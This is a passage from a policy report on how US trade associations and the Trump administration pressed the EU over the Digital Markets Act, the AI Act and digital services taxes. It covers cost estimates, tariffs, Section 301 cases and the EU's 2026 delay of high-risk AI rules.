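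The full study followed in July. According to CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025), the total was as much as $97.6 billion a year, with a "conservative" estimate of $38.9 billion. The higher figure is the sum of compliance costs, the top of the range for penalties, and lost revenue, in billions of dollars:

2.2 + 62.5 + 32.9 = 97.6

Potential penalties therefore make up almost two-thirds of the total. The largest competition fine the Commission had imposed was €4.3 billion, or about $5 billion, on Google in 2018. Each of the five companies would have to lose about two and a half times that amount every year to reach CCIA's upper figure, and nearly as much as Google's fine to reach its lower one.

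CCIA called this exposure "potential" in March, but in its September statement to Congress it said that EU rules "are imposing" costs of up to $97.6 billion a year.

The lost revenue is also hard to assess. CCIA attributed it to restrictions on products, and its *Costs to U.S. Companies from EU Digital Regulation* divides it into $14.8 billion from advertising and $18.1 billion from platforms, subscriptions and cloud services. Neither summary explains how CCIA worked out what the companies would have earned without the rules. Some of the lost revenue may also have gone to other American companies. If Apple collects less in app store fees from Netflix, for example, Netflix keeps that money.

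The compliance figure is more plausible. If the five companies are the American gatekeepers, $2.2 billion is about 0.12 percent of their combined revenue in 2024. CCIA attributed roughly $1 billion of it to the DMA and $750 million to the Digital Services Act, which leaves about $450 million for everything else. Its summaries give no figure for the AI Act, so the study is poor evidence of what that law costs. The duties for general-purpose models had not begun to apply when CCIA published the study. The total also excludes DSTs, which CCIA counted separately at $1.5 billion for Austria, France, Italy and Spain together in 2023.

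The Commission's own forecast of the DMA's costs was about €10 million a year, according to *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025), a Truth on the Market article critical of the law. CCIA's figure is roughly a hundred times as high. The Commission's forecast may well have been much too low, since the DMA forced gatekeepers to redesign some of their main products. But CCIA's members include several of the companies whose costs it was estimating.

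In its September statement, CCIA cited an estimate that the DMA's fines and compliance costs could total $22 billion to $50 billion. The estimate came from Suominen's *Implications of the European Union's Digital Regulations*, an earlier study that CCIA had also funded, though CCIA did not mention this in the statement.

Critics have challenged similar figures before. According to *Innovation or irrelevance* by SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, a Google-funded report predicted that new EU digital rules would lead to the loss of two million jobs and €85 billion in economic output. A former chief competition economist at the Commission quickly disputed the report.

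### Removing barriers without broad tariffs

The associations had good reasons to fear Trump's planned tariffs. CTA, whose members import a lot of hardware, estimated that moving the industry's supply chains to the United States would take more than $500 billion in direct investment. It told USTR that reciprocity should lead to "the removal, not the creation" of trade barriers. Major economies had already agreed to drop their tariffs on many information technology products, so new American tariffs would end a reciprocal arrangement. CTA also complained that the tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China suggested the administration's real aim was higher barriers on all sides.

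The Chamber wrote that its lists of foreign barriers were "not intended to justify the application of broad-based tariffs". It argued that Americans pay most of the cost of US tariffs, and that more than half of US imports are materials and parts that American manufacturers need. It also warned that foreign governments might retaliate against American services, whose exports had topped $1 trillion the previous year. Such retaliation would hurt the companies that the complaints about digital rules were supposed to help.

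The National Foreign Trade Council said tariffs were better used "as a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". It preferred negotiation and the enforcement of existing agreements, and it feared that the review might leave the foreign barriers in place while bringing higher American tariffs and retaliation. CCIA also asked for negotiations, aimed mainly at removing barriers.

But the associations did not object to every tariff threat. CTA and the National Foreign Trade Council welcomed the memorandum of 21 February, in which Trump promised tariffs in response to discriminatory digital taxes and fines. The Chamber praised the first Trump administration's "successful efforts" against DSTs, which had relied on Section 301 investigations and the threat of tariffs. The associations wanted the leverage that such threats gave American negotiators, but they could not control whether Trump carried them out.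 By September CCIA was urging Congress and the administration to consider "all available tools and remedies" against European digital rules, without ruling out tariffs.

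## What the US government did next, from April 2025 to December 2026

In spring 2025 American officials objected directly to the AI Act, but most of their later threats concerned the DMA, digital taxes and fines. President Trump repeatedly promised tariffs over European digital rules, but the tariffs he imposed or proposed on EU goods up to early December 2026 had other legal grounds.

### Spring 2025: the barriers report, the tariffs and a letter to Brussels

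USTR sent its 2025 National Trade Estimate to Trump and Congress on 31 March, according to the tax news site Regfollower. The tech associations got back much of what they had lost the year before. NetChoice (2025), a trade group for online businesses, was pleased that the report "squarely" addressed both the DMA and the AI Act. Public Citizen objected in *2025 Annual USTR Report Resurrects Corporate Wishlist* (2025) that USTR was again treating legitimate public interest policies as trade barriers, including European rules against deforestation and Canadian plans to cut plastic waste.

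The docket may have had no effect on the longer list, which the change of administration was enough to explain. USTR collects comments for the NTE separately, and CCIA and CTA had sent theirs the previous October.

The unified report on trade policy reached Trump on 1 April, and the White House published only an executive summary. On 2 April he declared a national emergency over the goods deficit and used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to impose tariffs on almost every country. He wrote in the executive order that he was acting on the results of the reviews he had ordered in January and February. USTR had collected the docket's comments for those reviews, so this is the closest official link between the filings and a government action. But the order doesn't cite the docket. It refers to the National Trade Estimate (NTE) for examples of non-tariff barriers, and it lists digital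 trade among many problems without naming any European law.

The filings could not have affected the rates. USTR published a formula for the tariff that would supposedly eliminate the goods deficit with each country. It contained two economic estimates, 4 and 0.25, which multiply to 1 and so cancel out. What remained was the deficit divided by imports, which Trump then cut in half. For the EU in 2024, in billions of dollars:

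235.6 ÷ 605.8 ≈ 39%, and half of that is about 20%

The formula behind the EU's 20 percent tariff took no account of the AI Act or of trade in services. The US surplus in digital services, which CCIA put at $282 billion worldwide in 2024, therefore did not lower any country's rate. The associations had asked USTR to avoid broad tariffs, but Trump imposed them within a month of the filing deadline. On 9 April he suspended the higher rates, leaving a general tariff of 10 percent.

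The government's most direct objection to the AI Act came in a letter from the US Mission to the EU to the European Commission and several European governments that spring. Bloomberg's *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook* reported that the Mission opposed adopting the Code of Practice in its current form because it considered the Code excessively burdensome. According to one person who knew the letter's contents, the Mission also wanted the EU to pause the AI Act's entire rollout until it had addressed American concerns. A Commission spokesman confirmed receiving the letter, but neither side published it, so outsiders cannot check whether it drew on the docket. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had complained to USTR about the Code in March but had not asked for a pause, so on this point the government went further than the Chamber's filing.

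### Summer 2025: a Canadian tax and a European deal

The associations' clearest victory was in Canada. Trump broke off trade talks on 27 June over Canada's digital services tax. Two days later, the day before the first payments were due, Canada announced it would rescind the tax. The associations had attacked the tax in their filings, but the Biden administration had also opposed it, and the payment deadline gave Trump a reason to act that week.

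In a letter to Trump dated 3 July (posted by NFTC, 2025), nine associations applauded the Canadian result and asked for the same firmness towards Europe. They listed the EU laws they considered discriminatory, unreasonable or burdensome, including the AI Act, the DMA and DSTs. Their specific demands were mostly about the DMA. They wanted changes to its thresholds, limits on fines, and an end to EU efforts to promote such laws in other countries. On AI, they were more worried about future restrictions than about any provision of the existing Act. They also warned that a trade deal that did not explicitly address digital rules would amount to "tacit approval" of them.

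The European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Digital Services Act, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act were "not part of trade negotiations from our side", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *EU tech rules off limits in Trump trade deal*.

On 10 July the Commission published the final Code of Practice. Developers who sign it must assess their most powerful models for four dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. This partly met the demands of the European lawmakers who had protested in March. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2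 August as planned, without the pause the US Mission had wanted.

Trump and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen reached a trade deal on 27 July at Turnberry in Scotland that capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15 percent. In a joint statement on 21 August, the two sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The EU confirmed it would not make large internet companies pay telecoms operators for network use, a proposal USTR had listed as a barrier even in its short 2024 report. Both sides agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions. The statement doesn't mention the AI Act, the DMA or DSTs, and its main provision on AI is an EU plan to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips.

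The deal failed the test the associations had set on 3 July. The US and the EU also interpreted it differently. Bloomberg Government's *Greer ‘Disappointed’ in EU Treatment of US Tech After Trade Deal* (2025) reported that Jamieson Greer, the Trade Representative, later said the deal contained language about "no discrimination against US digital actors". The joint statement has no such wording. Greer could reasonably argue that a discriminatory rule is an unjustified barrier, but the EU had never accepted that its rules discriminate.

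Four days after the statement, Trump threatened to impose "substantial" tariffs and chip export restrictions on countries that hinder American digital companies, a threat Fortune (2025) revisited that December. He named digital taxes and laws on digital services and markets, but not AI rules. The Commission replied that the EU and its member states had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on their territory. On 5 September the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump responded the same day by threatening a Section 301 investigation. The Commission imposed the fine under the EU's ordinary competition law, so repealing the DMA would not have prevented it.

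### Late 2025: new filings and a threat against European companies

The associations could list their complaints again in October 2025, when USTR collected comments for the 2026 NTE. CCIA (2025) listed 516 barriers in 61 countries, including obstacles to AI development. It credited the administration with the removal of enacted or proposed DSTs in Canada, India, Pakistan and New Zealand, and called the EU's commitments on digital trade encouraging. But a few weeks later, in *State of Play on Key Digital Trade Barriers* (2025), CCIA complained that the Commission kept opening DMA investigations "solely against U.S. companies" without resolving earlier ones.

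The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, listed the AI Act in its own comments to USTR among several EU measures that each cost, or were likely to cost, major American technology firms more than $100 million a year in direct compliance. This was closer to an estimate of the Act's cost than anything in the March filings.

By December 2025, Greer was openly "disappointed" in the EU. The EU had just fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act and opened competition investigations into how Alphabet and Meta used their own AI in their platforms, according to Semafor's *US ‘disappointed’ with EU over Big Tech treatment* (2025). European officials replied that they were only applying existing rules and had begun to delay or ease some upcoming ones.

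On 16 December USTR threatened individual European companies in a social media post. It complained of European lawsuits, taxes, fines and directives against American service providers, and named firms that had enjoyed free access to the American market. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* listed several, including the delivery company DHL, the software maker SAP and Mistral AI, France's leading developer of AI models. USTR noted that American law allows fees or restrictions on foreign services, and an unnamed source said the agency was preparing a Section 301 case. Fortune reported that USTR also promised the same treatment for other countries that followed the EU's approach.

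This threat fit the complaint better than a tariff on cars or wine would have, because it targeted services. Mistral was an odd choice if the grievance was the AI Act, since Mistral must also follow it. But in the post, USTR mentioned neither the AI Act nor the docket.

### 2026: the court ruling and the tariffs that replaced the old ones

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the emergency powers act did not authorise the president's tariffs. Trump replaced them with a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world, under a law that allows such tariffs for only 150 days. He needed a longer-lasting legal basis for tariffs before the new one expired in July, and Section 301 was the obvious choice.

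USTR opened two sets of cases in March, neither related to digital rules. The first covered "structural excess capacity" in manufacturing, meaning factories that produce more than the market needs, in 16 economies including the EU, according to EY (2026). The second asked whether 59 countries and the EU had failed to keep out goods made with forced labour. The lawyers Townsend, Lo and colleagues (2026) told clients that USTR intended the resulting tariffs to replace the ones the court had struck down.

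USTR took one case involving digital trade through to a result, against Brazil. It opened the case in July 2025, after Trump had written to Brazil's president complaining about attacks on American digital companies and the prosecution of former president Jair Bolsonaro. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent noted in *USTR Launches Brazil 301 Investigation, Requests Comments* that USTR opened it on its own initiative. USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* lists the subjects as digital trade and electronic payments, tariffs, corruption, intellectual property, ethanol and illegal deforestation. By November 2026 USTR had found Brazilian practices unreasonable, taken action, and begun asking for comments on changing that action. Because the case included so many other grievances, it is a poor guide to what would happen in a case about the DMA alone.

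USTR's May 2026 list of cases also included a petition about South Korea's treatment of Coupang, an American-listed online retailer that does most of its business there, but no case about EU digital rules.

Greer preferred to negotiate. In April he said he didn't want a Section 301 case that produced "tariffs just for tariffs' sake", and gave France as an example of what pressure could achieve without one. France had considered raising its digital services tax to 6 percent but held off, The Korea Times (2026) reported, though Greer still disliked the existing tax. That month he also confirmed that the United States was discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA) with the European Commission "for the first time ever". *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), published by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours the technology industry, quotes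 that remark and sets out what an investigation into the DMA might contain if those talks failed.

In June, Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. Because of the Supreme Court's ruling, he could no longer use the emergency powers act to impose such a tariff immediately.

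### July 2026: the investigation Trump announced

In *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*, Foo (2026) reported for Reuters on 21 July that 25 members of Congress, all Republicans, had written to Trump asking for action, including trade investigations. As Foo described it, the letter was about the DMA and not the AI Act. Seven of the members sat on the House trade subcommittee, including its chairman, Adrian Smith. The members objected that the Commission was likely to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the DMA, which would impose burdens that their European and Chinese competitors didn't face. They also asked why Temu and AliExpress had not been designated under it. If talks did not produce results quickly, they wanted the government to use "all available tools", including Section 301.

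The Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA on 23 July for favouring its own services in search and restricting app developers in its Play Store. Greer responded the same day in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). He also attacked two recent DMA actions on Google's Android and search services, which he called "de facto forced technology transfer". These actions probably came out of proceedings the Commission had opened in January on giving rival AI services access to Android features and to Google's search data. AI had therefore become part of the trade dispute through the DMA, as CTA had in March 2025 feared it might. Greer didn't mention the AI Act, DSTs or the docket. He said he still wanted dialogue, but that it could only take place "during a ceasefire".

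The next day Trump announced on social media that the United States would immediately investigate the EU for "robbing" American companies. He predicted that the fines would be "entirely reversed" and that a substantial tariff would follow (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*). The Commission's chief spokesperson welcomed the American call for dialogue but insisted on the EU's regulatory "autonomy" (Euronews, 2026).

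USTR has to open a Section 301 case, so a post by the president doesn't start one. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* estimated that a new case would take months, and suggested that Trump could instead revive a dormant first-term investigation into European digital taxes. USTR does not appear to have published a formal notice for the promised case by early December.

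In the meantime, USTR acted on other European policies. In October it began examining whether the EU's carbon tax on imports harms American producers, according to Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*. In November USTR (2026) announced that the manufacturing practices of 14 economies were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026) reported that USTR had proposed a 15 percent tariff on EU goods, with comments due on 5 January 2027. The rate matches the ceiling agreed at Turnberry, which suggests that USTR was trying to restore the deal's terms on a firmer legal basis, not to punish the EU for its digital rules.

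### The EU delays part of the AI Act

The EU changed the AI Act while the US government argued mostly about the DMA. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. The proposal would apply the rules for high-risk AI once technical standards and other support were available, at most 16 months later than planned, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules for AI inside regulated products will apply from August 2028.

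The EU published the final law on 24 July 2026, the day Trump announced his investigation, and it entered into force three days later, the law firm Cooley noted. Most of the high-risk rules would otherwise have begun to apply less than a week after that.

Some of the amendments made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026, the EU banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. It also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The main duties for developers of general-purpose models stayed the same, and the Commission could still fine those developers from August 2026, as the reference site Your AI Reference had reported when negotiators reached their agreement.

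The Commission presented the omnibus as a way to make Europe more competitive. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) traced it to a February 2025 plan to reduce unnecessary regulatory burdens, and to a report on the European economy in which former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi had warned that excessive regulation was holding European companies back. Another, practical reason was that the technical standards for high-risk AI were still unfinished.

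There is some evidence that American pressure mattered too. A senior EU official told the Financial Times that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on possible changes to the AI Act, Fortune (2025) reported shortly before the proposal. Agence Europe's *European Commission pressured to agree to postponement* described the Commission as acting under pressure from the United States, among others. The US Mission had asked for a pause that spring. The Commission denied that it was retreating, and one of its officials told reporters that "simplification is not deregulation" (Cyprus Mail, 2025).

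The timing suggests that US pressure was not the main cause of the EU's delay. Draghi published his report in September 2024, before Trump won the election, and the Commission announced its simplification plan before USTR opened the docket. On 3 July 2025, the same day as the American associations' letter, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, also asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. US pressure may have made the delay easier to agree on, but the EU postponed rules that also worried its own manufacturers while keeping the duties for general-purpose models that the US Mission had tried to stop.
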